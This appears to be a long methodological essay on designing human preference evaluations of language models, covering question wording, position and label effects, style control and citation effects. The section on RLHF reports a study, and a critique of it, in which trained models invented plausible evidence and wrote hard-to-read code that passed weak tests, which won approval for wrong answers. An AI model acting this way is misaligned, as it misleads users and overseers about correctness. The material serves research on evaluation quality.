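The wording of the scale may explain part of the gap. In the instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a score of 7 means a perfect answer that the rater could not improve, whereas in the pairwise version, the rater picks the "least wrong" answer. Bansal and colleagues say that people received the same guidelines as the model. If those guidelines included these phrases, people answered a different question in each format.

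Whoever designs the evaluation must also decide how to handle ties. When workers compared answers directly, they called about 31% of pairs equal, and the standard training method discards such pairs. If workers can't mark a tie, small features of the layout or the length of an answer may determine which one they choose. Scoring each answer separately on a scale also produces ties. About 41% of pairs came out equal this way, in part because people gave so many answers the top mark.

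### When a developer may shape the answer

In 2020, OpenAI researchers wanted labels that matched their own judgment, so correcting a rater made sense, but the same correction would ruin a survey of public opinion. Coyne argues that, before writing the question, developers should decide which of three roles raters have.

Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to examine. The developer may give them worked examples, test them against its own labels and overrule them. Under *evidence*, raters tell the developer a fact, or a community's view, that it does not already know. The developer may recruit people with relevant knowledge and explain the task, but if it throws out answers because it dislikes them, it no longer has evidence. Under *authority*, the raters' decision counts because of who they are, much as a jury's does. Coyne thinks this requires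 that the group be random or representative and that the developer has agreed to give the group's decisions weight even when it disagrees.

| Role | Example of a question | A task it suits | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Tone and style | Compare them with the developer's own |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Medication doses | See whether informed raters agree |
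| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Offensive language | Check that raters represent the community |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Political controversies | Check that selection was random or representative |

On this view, high agreement is a good sign when raters are checking a medication dose, but when they are supposed to represent a divided public, it may mean that the developer has removed the dissenters. Coyne therefore recommends separate labelling projects for separate qualities, each with its own raters, wording and checks. Someone must then decide how much each quality counts, and he accepts that his proposal leaves this open. A developer could consult the public on every quality and still control the outcome by deciding how much each one counts.

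His argument also depends on raters taking up the role that the wording suggests, and he calls for experiments on this. Existing results are mixed. Raters in the driving game followed instructions well after training, but changing the question alone had a detectable effect in only some cases. Results from the ultimatum game suggest that people who learn what their answers are for may start to act as legislators without being asked to.

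I would also question Coyne's example of tone, which he assigns to extension partly because developers have property rights in their models and a reputation to protect. Tone also affects users, and a model that flatters them can do harm that has little to do with the company's brand.

The driving experiments fit this scheme fairly well. Teaching raters a rule for reporting values that everyone already knows is a legitimate way to improve a measurement, but using the same technique on political answers and then presenting the labels as the public's choice would be the kind of misrepresentation Coyne worries about.

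### Checking a draft question

Most problems with a question are cheap to find before the main labelling begins. A draft should go through at least these checks:

1. Write down whose judgment the label is supposed to capture, and put that in the question.
2. Have a few raters explain the question in their own words. Experts who agree among themselves are a poor substitute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the wordings for their first question experiment by a ranked-choice vote, and the winning question for regret had no detectable effect.
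3. Include pairs on which the possible readings disagree, as Routes A and B do. For a chatbot, one answer might be short and correct, and the other thorough with a small error. If raters split evenly, find out whether they disagree about the answers or about the question.
4. Search the instructions and the labels on the scale for words such as "detailed" or "comprehensive", which reward a quality that the question doesn't mention.
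5. Give some raters the same items in both formats, and repeat a few items in the same format. The repeats show how much inconsistency to expect before blaming the format.
6. Tell every group of raters the same thing about how their labels will be used.
7. At the end of the pilot, ask raters how often they agreed with the rule they were following, and publish the number of people excluded from each version.
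8. Count people as well as labels. Estimates of how large a pilot must be assume independent labels, and 400 labels from nine people are not independent.

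## Deciding the order, grouping and labels of what raters see

Once the question is written, someone has to decide which answer appears first, how many judgments go on each screen, how long a session lasts, and whether raters know who wrote each answer. Visible source labels have a well-documented effect on people, though not in every setting. The evidence on the effect of answer order is more mixed, but order is the easiest of these choices to correct.

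### Which answer comes first

A *position effect* is a change in judgment caused by where or when an item appears. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found little sign of this effect in *PARIKSHA*, a study of about 90,000 human judgments of 30 models in ten Indian languages. In the paired comparisons, workers read two answers on a smartphone, with the models' names hidden, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and the verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time.

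Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, got a less reassuring result from 75 crowd workers, who each judged 15 pairs of answers in both orders. On average, workers chose the same position both times, and so a different answer, in 20% of pairs. Someone tossing a coin would choose a given position twice about 25% of the time. But the 20% covers only the position that workers more commonly repeated. They leaned clearly towards that position if they almost never chose the other one twice, but if they did so nearly as often, they were inconsistent without leaning either way.

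Several differences might explain the gap between the two studies. The workers in India could declare a tie and spent about five minutes on each judgment. The researchers also used the majority vote of three people, which hides some of the inconsistency in individual judgments.

Neither result separates the effect of position from raters' ordinary inconsistency, which can be large. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which uses of antithesis in research papers annoyed them. When they were shown 80 items again without being told, one person kept 61 of the original labels and the other kept 67, even though nothing had been swapped.

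*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a third dataset, in which raters supplied by the contractor Scale AI preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that either the later answer made a stronger impression or stronger models wrote more of the second answers. The second answer won 56% of "slightly better" verdicts and 52% of firmer ones. A position effect would produce this pattern, but so might a small difference in model quality. The raters also gave the second answer the higher helpfulness score more often, but they scored both answers just before choosing, so the order could have affected the scores too.

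A fixed order can make raters' choices impossible to interpret. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the interface always listed the correct answer first on one set of four-option questions. People chose it 38.2% of the time, more than guessing would produce, but we cannot tell from the data whether they knew some answers or favoured the top slot. On other question sets, where the order was random, they chose the top slot only 20.9% of the time.

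Results for AI judges are a poor guide to human raters because order affects different models so differently. In tests by Koo and colleagues, one small model chose the last answer in both orders for 95% of pairs, while GPT-4 chose the first in both orders for 17%. Across 27 runs analysed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the verdict depended on order for a median of 40% of items. The judge in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) changed about 9% of its verdicts when the order changed. Position bias can also be stronger in people than in AI agents, as *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found when both chose from a list of 48 songs in random order.

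### Separating position from content

The remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means showing each item equally often in each position. The arithmetic is simplest in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An even contest has log-odds of 0. In the logistic formula behind reward models, the log-odds are the difference between the two items' rewards.

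Suppose answer A's log-odds of beating answer B are 0.6 when A comes first and −0.2 when it comes second. A then wins 65% of the time in first place and 45% in second, so whoever fixes the order picks the winner. Let c be the difference due to content and p the bonus for coming first:

c + p = 0.6

c − p = −0.2

Adding the equations gives 2c = 0.4, so c = 0.2. Subtracting them gives 2p = 0.8, so p = 0.4. A is slightly better and would win about 55% of the time without a position effect, but the position effect is twice as large as the difference in content.

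Here, averaging the two percentages gives almost the same answer as averaging the log-odds, but the answers differ when the position effect is large. If c = 1 and p = 3, A wins 98% of the time in first place and 12% in second. The average is 55%, but A would win 73% of the time on content alone. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes a similar case for AI judges. A judge that takes the first text 80% of the time, and otherwise picks the AI-written text nine times in ten, picks the AI text only 58% of the time across both orders. A balanced design can therefore prevent position from favouring either side but still understate the difference between them.

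Random order also removes the average bias, but it leaves noise in each label. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries collected about one label per item so that it could cover more items. With a single label, the effect of order can't cancel out within a pair. In the example above, A has either a 65% or a 45% chance of getting the label, depending on which order is drawn. Over thousands of pairs, these errors fall in both directions, so they make the rewards noisier without biasing them on average.

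Order, like other aspects of presentation, matters most when two answers are close in quality. Reversing the order changes the likely winner only if the position effect is larger than the content difference. With p still at 0.4, a far better answer (c = 3) wins 97% of the time when shown first and 93% when shown second.

Sometimes the interface makes one position easier to choose. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, and pressing Shift and Tab together accepts the bottom one. The researchers randomise which model goes on top and record its position with every vote, so an analyst can estimate p as well as c. The tool also waits until both suggestions are ready before showing either, to reduce the influence of speed.

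### Grouping judgments on a screen

Raters often answer several questions about the same text, and whoever builds the task decides whether to ask them together. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five screen structures and asked them to mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. Everyone received the same definitions, and nearly every tweet received labels from three people under each structure.

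| Screen structure | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The structure changed each rate by about 7 percentage points. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common design because it needs fewer clicks. People may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them think more about the difference. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers regret not including a version with the boxes in reverse order.

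The researchers then trained copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each structure. They tested every copy on labels from all five structures, using *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's success rates on tweets with and without the feature. For offensive language, the copies trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. How a task is divided into screens can therefore affect a trained model even when the tweets and definitions stay the same. The lower score doesn't mean the single-screen labels were wrong, since four-fifths of the test labels came from structures that split the task. No structure was clearly best, so Kern and colleagues recommend using more than one.

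A new interface can also make raters less consistent with one another. Gooding and colleagues had six trained raters at Google pick the best of five summaries on a familiar screen, then rank as many of the best as they liked on a new screen that let them highlight matching words. Average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.52 over the last 100 items on the new screen, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. But the task and the layout changed together, so the drop cannot be attributed to the screen alone.

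All six raters said the highlighting was useful, including one who never used it. The researchers suspect that raters may praise a tool to protect their jobs. Evaluators testing whether an interface helps should therefore observe how raters use it as well as ask for their opinions.

### Place in a long session

In the experiment on tweets, people applied each label less often when they assigned it on their second pass through the tweets. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that task came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it. Familiarity could also explain the drop, since people had already read every tweet by their second pass.

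The items a rater has just seen can also affect their ratings. One rater who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion and product reviews, and in a 2024 study of hate speech led by Jacob Beck, a member of Kern's team. Showing each rater the items in a different random order prevents a text from always following the same one. It may also increase disagreement, because raters then see each text in different contexts.

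A long run of identical labels may be a sign of fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people labelling the sentiment of texts in batches. Their average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, most clearly for two of them. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell fastest. Runs can also lengthen because a batch contains more texts of one kind, so they justify a closer look but don't prove that someone has stopped reading.

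Other long tasks show little decline within a session. The two people who marked annoying antitheses had fairly steady rates within each batch, but one of them marked 5.6% of the recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. Because the items were in random order, this shift affected all groups of papers alike. Similarly, if every batch contains answers from all the models, drift distorts a comparison of how often the models give harmful answers less than it distorts an estimate of any one model's rate.

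### Telling raters who wrote it

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) ran a controlled test of source labels. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one dull story about a bus journey in 99 styles, and GPT-4's own versions of 30 of those passages. For each of five styles, 556 people chose which of two passages matched it better. Some saw no source, some saw the true labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

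| Labels | People choosing the AI text | AI judges choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the 13 AI judges' choices by 34.3. The calculation used for position also works here. For people, the log-odds of choosing the AI text were −0.09 with correct labels and 0.47 with swapped ones, so the content difference is 0.19 and the label effect is 0.28. With a content difference of 0.19, people should choose the AI text 54.7% of the time when there are no labels, which is close to the actual 55.3%.

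However, some of the effect may come from a famous writer's name, because one label credited Queneau and his translator while the other said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The researchers repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only AI judges took part in that version.

Many experiments on people also show that knowing AI was involved changes their judgments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants overall, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they were labelled as AI-made. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know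 the source.

An AI label does not always lower ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), researchers gave readers two stories with an AI label, a human label or no label, and the ratings did not reliably differ. Readers did assume that the "AI" stories had taken far less time to write. Both stories were short, uplifting and generated by the same system, so the result may not extend to other writing. In a study of Airbnb profiles described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), an AI label lowered trust only when people believed that the set mixed human and AI writing.

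These experiments compare AI with people, whereas most evaluations compare one AI with another. If both answers are labelled as AI, any general penalty for AI may largely cancel out, leaving only the effect of each developer's reputation. There is much less evidence on that effect. Koo and colleagues found that real model names changed AI judges' choices, but they did not test people, whom they considered unlikely to be affected. That assumption is doubtful for raters who have a favourite chatbot or work for one of the developers. Until someone tests it, hiding which system or developer produced an output, known as *blinding*, is an easy precaution.

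Hiding a model's name may not hide the source, because raters may recognise the model's habits. One check is to ask them to guess who wrote each answer, but the guesses need careful interpretation. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who saw no labels tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whoever had made them, and ratings and guesses were linked whichever question came first. A rater who prefers an answer and attributes it to a favourite model may have recognised the model, or may have inferred the source from how good the answer seemed. It is therefore better to ask a separate group to guess and to count how often they are right.

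### Running a blind, balanced comparison

For a comparison of two models, these steps cover most of the risks:

1. **Randomise.** Put each model first in exactly half of its comparisons, chosen at random. Shuffle the items separately for each rater, and include both models in every batch.
2. **Record positions.** Store the position, batch, time and rater with each label. If the order is random, the first answer should win about half the decided contests, whichever model is better. With 2,500 independent votes, chance typically moves that share by only one percentage point. Check individual raters too, since one who favours the first answer can cancel out another who favours the second.
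3. **Repeat some pairs.** Show about 10% again with the answers swapped and a similar number unchanged, well apart from the originals. The unchanged pairs measure ordinary inconsistency. Among the swapped pairs, count how often raters chose the first position twice and how often they chose the second twice. If 40 pairs split 20–20, there is no sign of a general leaning, but a 30–10 split is strong evidence of one.
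4. **Blind the source.** Remove names, logos and sentences in which a model identifies itself, and reveal both answers at the same moment so that speed does not give one away.
5. **Test the blind.** Show a separate group some labelled examples from each model, then ask them to identify the authors of new answers. If they are right much more than half the time, report the evaluation as only partly blind. Rewriting both answers in a common style might restore the blind, but it would also change what the raters are judging.

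## Separating the content of an answer from its style

Counterbalancing works because the evaluator can decide which answer comes first, but the model being judged determines an answer's length, confidence and citations.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between what a developer wants (say, correct answers), what people approve in the time they have, and the reward model's score, which is what training raises. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, a model can earn a higher score just by becoming more convincing, even without a plan to deceive anyone.

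Raters do have such blind spots. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as early evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), crowd workers, experts and AI models compared deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

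### How style control works

*Style control* is a statistical adjustment that estimates which model people would prefer if the models' answers were equal in length, formatting and similar features. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard now called Arena, where GPT-4o-mini had ranked surprisingly high and Claude models surprisingly low.

The method adds a term for each feature to the Bradley-Terry model. With one feature, the formula is:

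log-odds(A beats B) = (quality of A − quality of B) + g × (style difference)

For length, the style difference is A's number of tokens (words or pieces of words) minus B's, divided by their total. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS treats headers, bold text and lists the same way, then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable. A program finds the quality ratings and coefficients g that together make the actual votes most probable. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by the quality ratings alone.

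Suppose evaluators compare models A and B 1,000 times, and A's answer is longer in 900 of the comparisons. For simplicity, let the style difference be +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| | Contests | A wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 900 | 517 (57%) | 0.3 |
| A's answer is shorter | 100 | 38 (38%) | −0.5 |

A wins 555 of the 1,000 contests and looks like the better model. Let q be the difference in quality:

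q + g = 0.3

q − g = −0.5

Solving these equations the same way as those for position and content gives q = −0.1 and g = 0.4. At equal length, A would win only about 47.5% of the time, so B moves ahead.

This estimate depends heavily on the 100 contests in which A wrote less. Because there are so few, q has a standard error of about 0.11, and a careful analyst with only these votes would call the two models tied. If A had always written more, nobody could separate q from g. A leaderboard avoids this problem by estimating one length coefficient from all its pairs of models, which assumes that length matters equally for every pair.

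In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web. They found a length coefficient of 0.334 over all questions but 0.156 for factual look-ups, where people presumably want little more than the fact. A single coefficient therefore corrects too much for length on factual questions and too little on other questions.

On Chatbot Arena, length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, which is the usual scaling, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. A coefficient thus depends on which other features the analyst includes, and so does the ranking:

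| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus could rank 8th, 10th or 14th, depending on which of three defensible adjustments is used. Whoever picks the features to adjust for has some of the same power over the result as the person who designs the screen, and should pick them before seeing the ranking.

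Arena has since added emoji and tone to the list of features, using a Google model to classify each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. After this change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 Arena has used the same kind of regression to correct votes collected during ordinary chats for a bias towards the answer on the left and a bias towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

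### When style is part of the quality

Style control can hold length equal, but an evaluator still has to decide whether it should. If A's longer answers in the 1,000 votes above contain padding, B is the better model and the adjustment corrects the result. If the extra length instead shows the working that a reader needs to follow a calculation, A deserved to win and the adjustment wrongly removes its win. The votes are the same in both cases, so q and g are too.

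LMSYS gives a similar example, a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It also accepts that deciding what to treat as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation.

Tone is also hard to separate from content. In Arena's data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which suggests that voters favour cheerfulness. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena says this is probably because some users ask to be insulted ("Roast me") and vote for the chatbot that does it properly. Correcting for tone in those cases would penalise the model that followed the instruction.

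The adjustment can also leave a bias in place, because the "quality" rating reflects everything that affects votes apart from the chosen features, whether good or bad. An invented statistic, for example, adds little length and no formatting, so any votes it attracts count towards quality.

Randomised experiments, which LMSYS said it hoped to run, would partly separate style from content. If some people see an answer with bold text and others see the same words without it, any difference in votes comes from the bold text. Length is harder to test because nobody can add 200 words to an answer without changing what it says. Even a perfect experiment would only measure the effect of a feature. Headings may help someone skimming a repair manual and get in the way of someone who wants comfort, and evaluators cannot determine from voting data which reader the evaluation is for. It would be sensible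 to publish both rankings and explain which decision each is meant to inform.

### Citations, which are both style and content

A citation makes an answer look trustworthy even to a reader who never opens the source, while a reader who does open it can check whether the answer is trustworthy. Citations are therefore a good way to test whether raters respond to style or to content, because a researcher can compare each source with the claim it is supposed to support.

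Miroyan and colleagues ran Search Arena as a tab on Chatbot Arena for seven weeks in 2025 and collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, an AI system opened the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the claim next to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Voters favored answers with more supporting citations (0.29) and answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

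People may well have been impressed by citations they did not check, but the evidence is correlational, as the researchers stress. Thorough answers may simply contain more citations of every kind. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were tangential, while others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond what the cited page said, which even a careful reader might miss.

Voters also responded to which sources an answer cited. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, and the researchers found that the articles cited in the losing answers were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events. The researchers also randomised whether citations appeared in a standard format or the developer's own, which made no significant difference to the votes.

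*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern on a platform for questions about scientific literature. The coefficient was again positive for supporting citations but negative for irrelevant or contradicting ones, and the number of citations hardly mattered.

| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Visitors to a public website | Researchers; the first 102 had each published at least two papers and had an hour of training |
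| Questions | Anything people might search for, from sports news to laptops | Scientific literature |
| Sources | Each system ran its own search | Both models received the same passages from papers |
| Display | Clickable citations in a standard or developer's format | Plain text, with formatting removed |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
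| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The difference could come from the researchers' expertise, but it could also come from the questions, the sources or the display, which all changed along with the raters. Someone asking about their own field may recognise a cited paper without opening it, and an odd citation may stand out when both models work from the same passages. The researchers were consistent, giving the same verdict 94% of the time when they judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later. But isolating the effect of expertise would require showing both groups the same answers on the same screen.

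The categories also differ slightly, because SciArena counts irrelevant and contradicting citations together. A strong dislike of contradictions could therefore account for part of its negative coefficient. The signs of the coefficients are safer to compare than their sizes, since each study scales its features to its own data. Zhao and colleagues take their lower length coefficient as evidence of more reliable votes, but their clean-up of the answers could also have lowered it by leaving less variation in length for voters to react to.

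*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons in more detail. Because it uses the same votes, it cannot count as independent confirmation. It measures the diversity of citations as well as their number. An answer that cites ten papers once each is more diverse than one that cites the same paper ten times. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point rise in an answer's chance of winning, and an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point fall.

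The SciArena paper had reported a small *positive* coefficient for the number of citations. The two results are less contradictory than they look because, if diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already used, which readers may find tiresome. When Hou and colleagues also controlled for differences between AI models, subjects and types of question, and for how much unique content each answer has, the preference for longer answers disappeared too. So a published finding that raters like citations or length can disappear or reverse when researchers add a reasonable variable.

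Hou and colleagues found the same two preferences in 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, where people with doctoral training judged answers from two models. They also counted citation mismatches, where a number in the text has no entry in the reference list or an entry is never cited in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches was associated with a chance of winning that was 10 percentage points lower. Readers can spot a mismatch without leaving the page, so this result doesn't show whether the experts also opened the sources. The sample is also small and covers only one pair of models.

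AI judges, which many developers use in place of people, cannot open the sources in this setup. When Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists but left the answers unchanged, four AI judges marked answers down by 6 to 20 points for garbled titles or wrong years. Attaching the wrong web address to each title lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points, though it would stop any reader who tried to check the sources.

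If raters do not check sources, an evaluator can make checking easier or do it for them. Hou and colleagues suggest giving raters explicit criteria for citations and a tool that displays the cited passage. Evaluators can also ask separate questions about separate qualities. When Wu and Aji tried this, AI judges became noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. Arena does some of the checking for raters. Because votes may miss factual errors, it now offers a ranking that combines votes with checks of the claims in a sample of answers. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, updated in July 2026, visitors must switch this ranking on. Most people keep default settings, so most visitors will probably see the ranking based on votes alone. Arena also chooses how much weight the combined ranking gives to accuracy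 relative to popularity.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

The citation studies measure what raters respond to at one moment. Wen and colleagues asked what happens after a model is trained on such responses. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they knew the correct answers.

In the first task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. In the second task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

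RLHF raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but made the outputs barely more correct. The table shows how often people approved the model's outputs on questions it got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
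| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' outputs. On the reading task they used their full three minutes for both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The outputs had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible, and its arguments no longer shifted from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that people wrote, even when they failed the benchmark's harder tests.

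The three-minute limit matters because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), and a person reading at normal speed gets through perhaps a fifth of that in the time. Wen and colleagues chose the limit to imitate real labelling work and did not test what evaluators with more time would have done.

The original paper presented the result as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. A critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which appeared on the 2026 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, reports two major bugs in the code for the reading task. First, the software cut each story off after about 480 tokens during training. In 86–88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. Second, the reward model never saw the story. Because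 the model often could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code for the version that used Chatbot Arena votes and reproduced the original training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

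They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, which is more than their results support. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward no longer rose at accuracy's expense. The newer model or the new prompt must therefore have been enough to remove the original pattern. Access to the full story explains only why the model learned to answer correctly.

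The critique also has gaps. The researchers had only enough computing power to run one corrected experiment, so they did not fix the other reading setup or the programming task. They also did not repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens. The cap may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would be a more mundane explanation for why people found its programs hard to read.

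Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They argued that real raters have too little time to check a long text, so a realistic reward should have the same limitation. They also pointed out that common training software truncates text, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything better. They stand by the word "unintended" but accept that others might define it differently.

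The point about the reward model has some force, although the people in their own study had the story and could at least search it. But a rater's lack of time is no reason to also withhold most of the story from the model in training, which has to answer questions about it. The paper had not mentioned either choice, so readers assumed the setup was normal.

Both sides agree that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. The critics add that this has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users. They are right to doubt that the experiment shows how often it happens when developers train on labels from paid raters. The rises of 24 and 18 points do not estimate the effect of a well-built training run.

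The measurements on people hold up better, because the bugs affected how the models learned to write and not how evaluators judged the finished answers. People working under a time limit, and trying as hard as before, approved far more wrong answers once a model had trained against a judge that could not check them. In the corrected experiment, the model could find the right answer and its judge had the text to check it against, so correct answers earned more reward than answers that only sounded correct. The danger should be greatest when neither condition holds, because the problem is too hard for the model and the evidence is too long for the rater to check. Developers increasingly use AI for such work, and anyone who gives raters three minutes for a 5,000-token document creates the second of these problems themselves.

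## Testing whether the results depend on the setting

There are several reasonable ways to design any evaluation, and finding out whether a result would hold under another design requires collecting some of the judgments again under that design. An evaluator who worries that a three-minute limit shaped the verdicts can give some raters thirty minutes and compare the verdicts. The evaluator can test wording, order and layout the same way.

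### What a second label can reveal

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = β (item) + ρ (rater) + σ (occasion)

An ambiguous item misleads nearly everyone (β). A rater without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it appears (ρ). A tired rater may click "false" on the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, despite knowing it is true (σ).

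If the same rater sees the same item twice on the same screen, only σ can differ. If the screen makes bullet points look better than they are, it will do so both times, so the rater will give the same answer twice and the data will look reliable. Strain that all the raters share would be hidden in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes such strain as a source of bias but does not measure it. To detect these effects, the evaluator has to change something about the setting.

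| Test | How to run it | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Show the same item later, unchanged | Carelessness, or the lack of a firm view | Anything the setting does every time |
| Reword | Ask the same thing in equivalent words | Sensitivity to wording | Raters who misread both versions in the same way |
| Flip | Swap the positions of the two answers | A preference for one position | Effects of the rest of the screen |
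| Randomise | Assign each rater by chance to one of two interfaces | Any effect of the differences between them | Effects of features they share |

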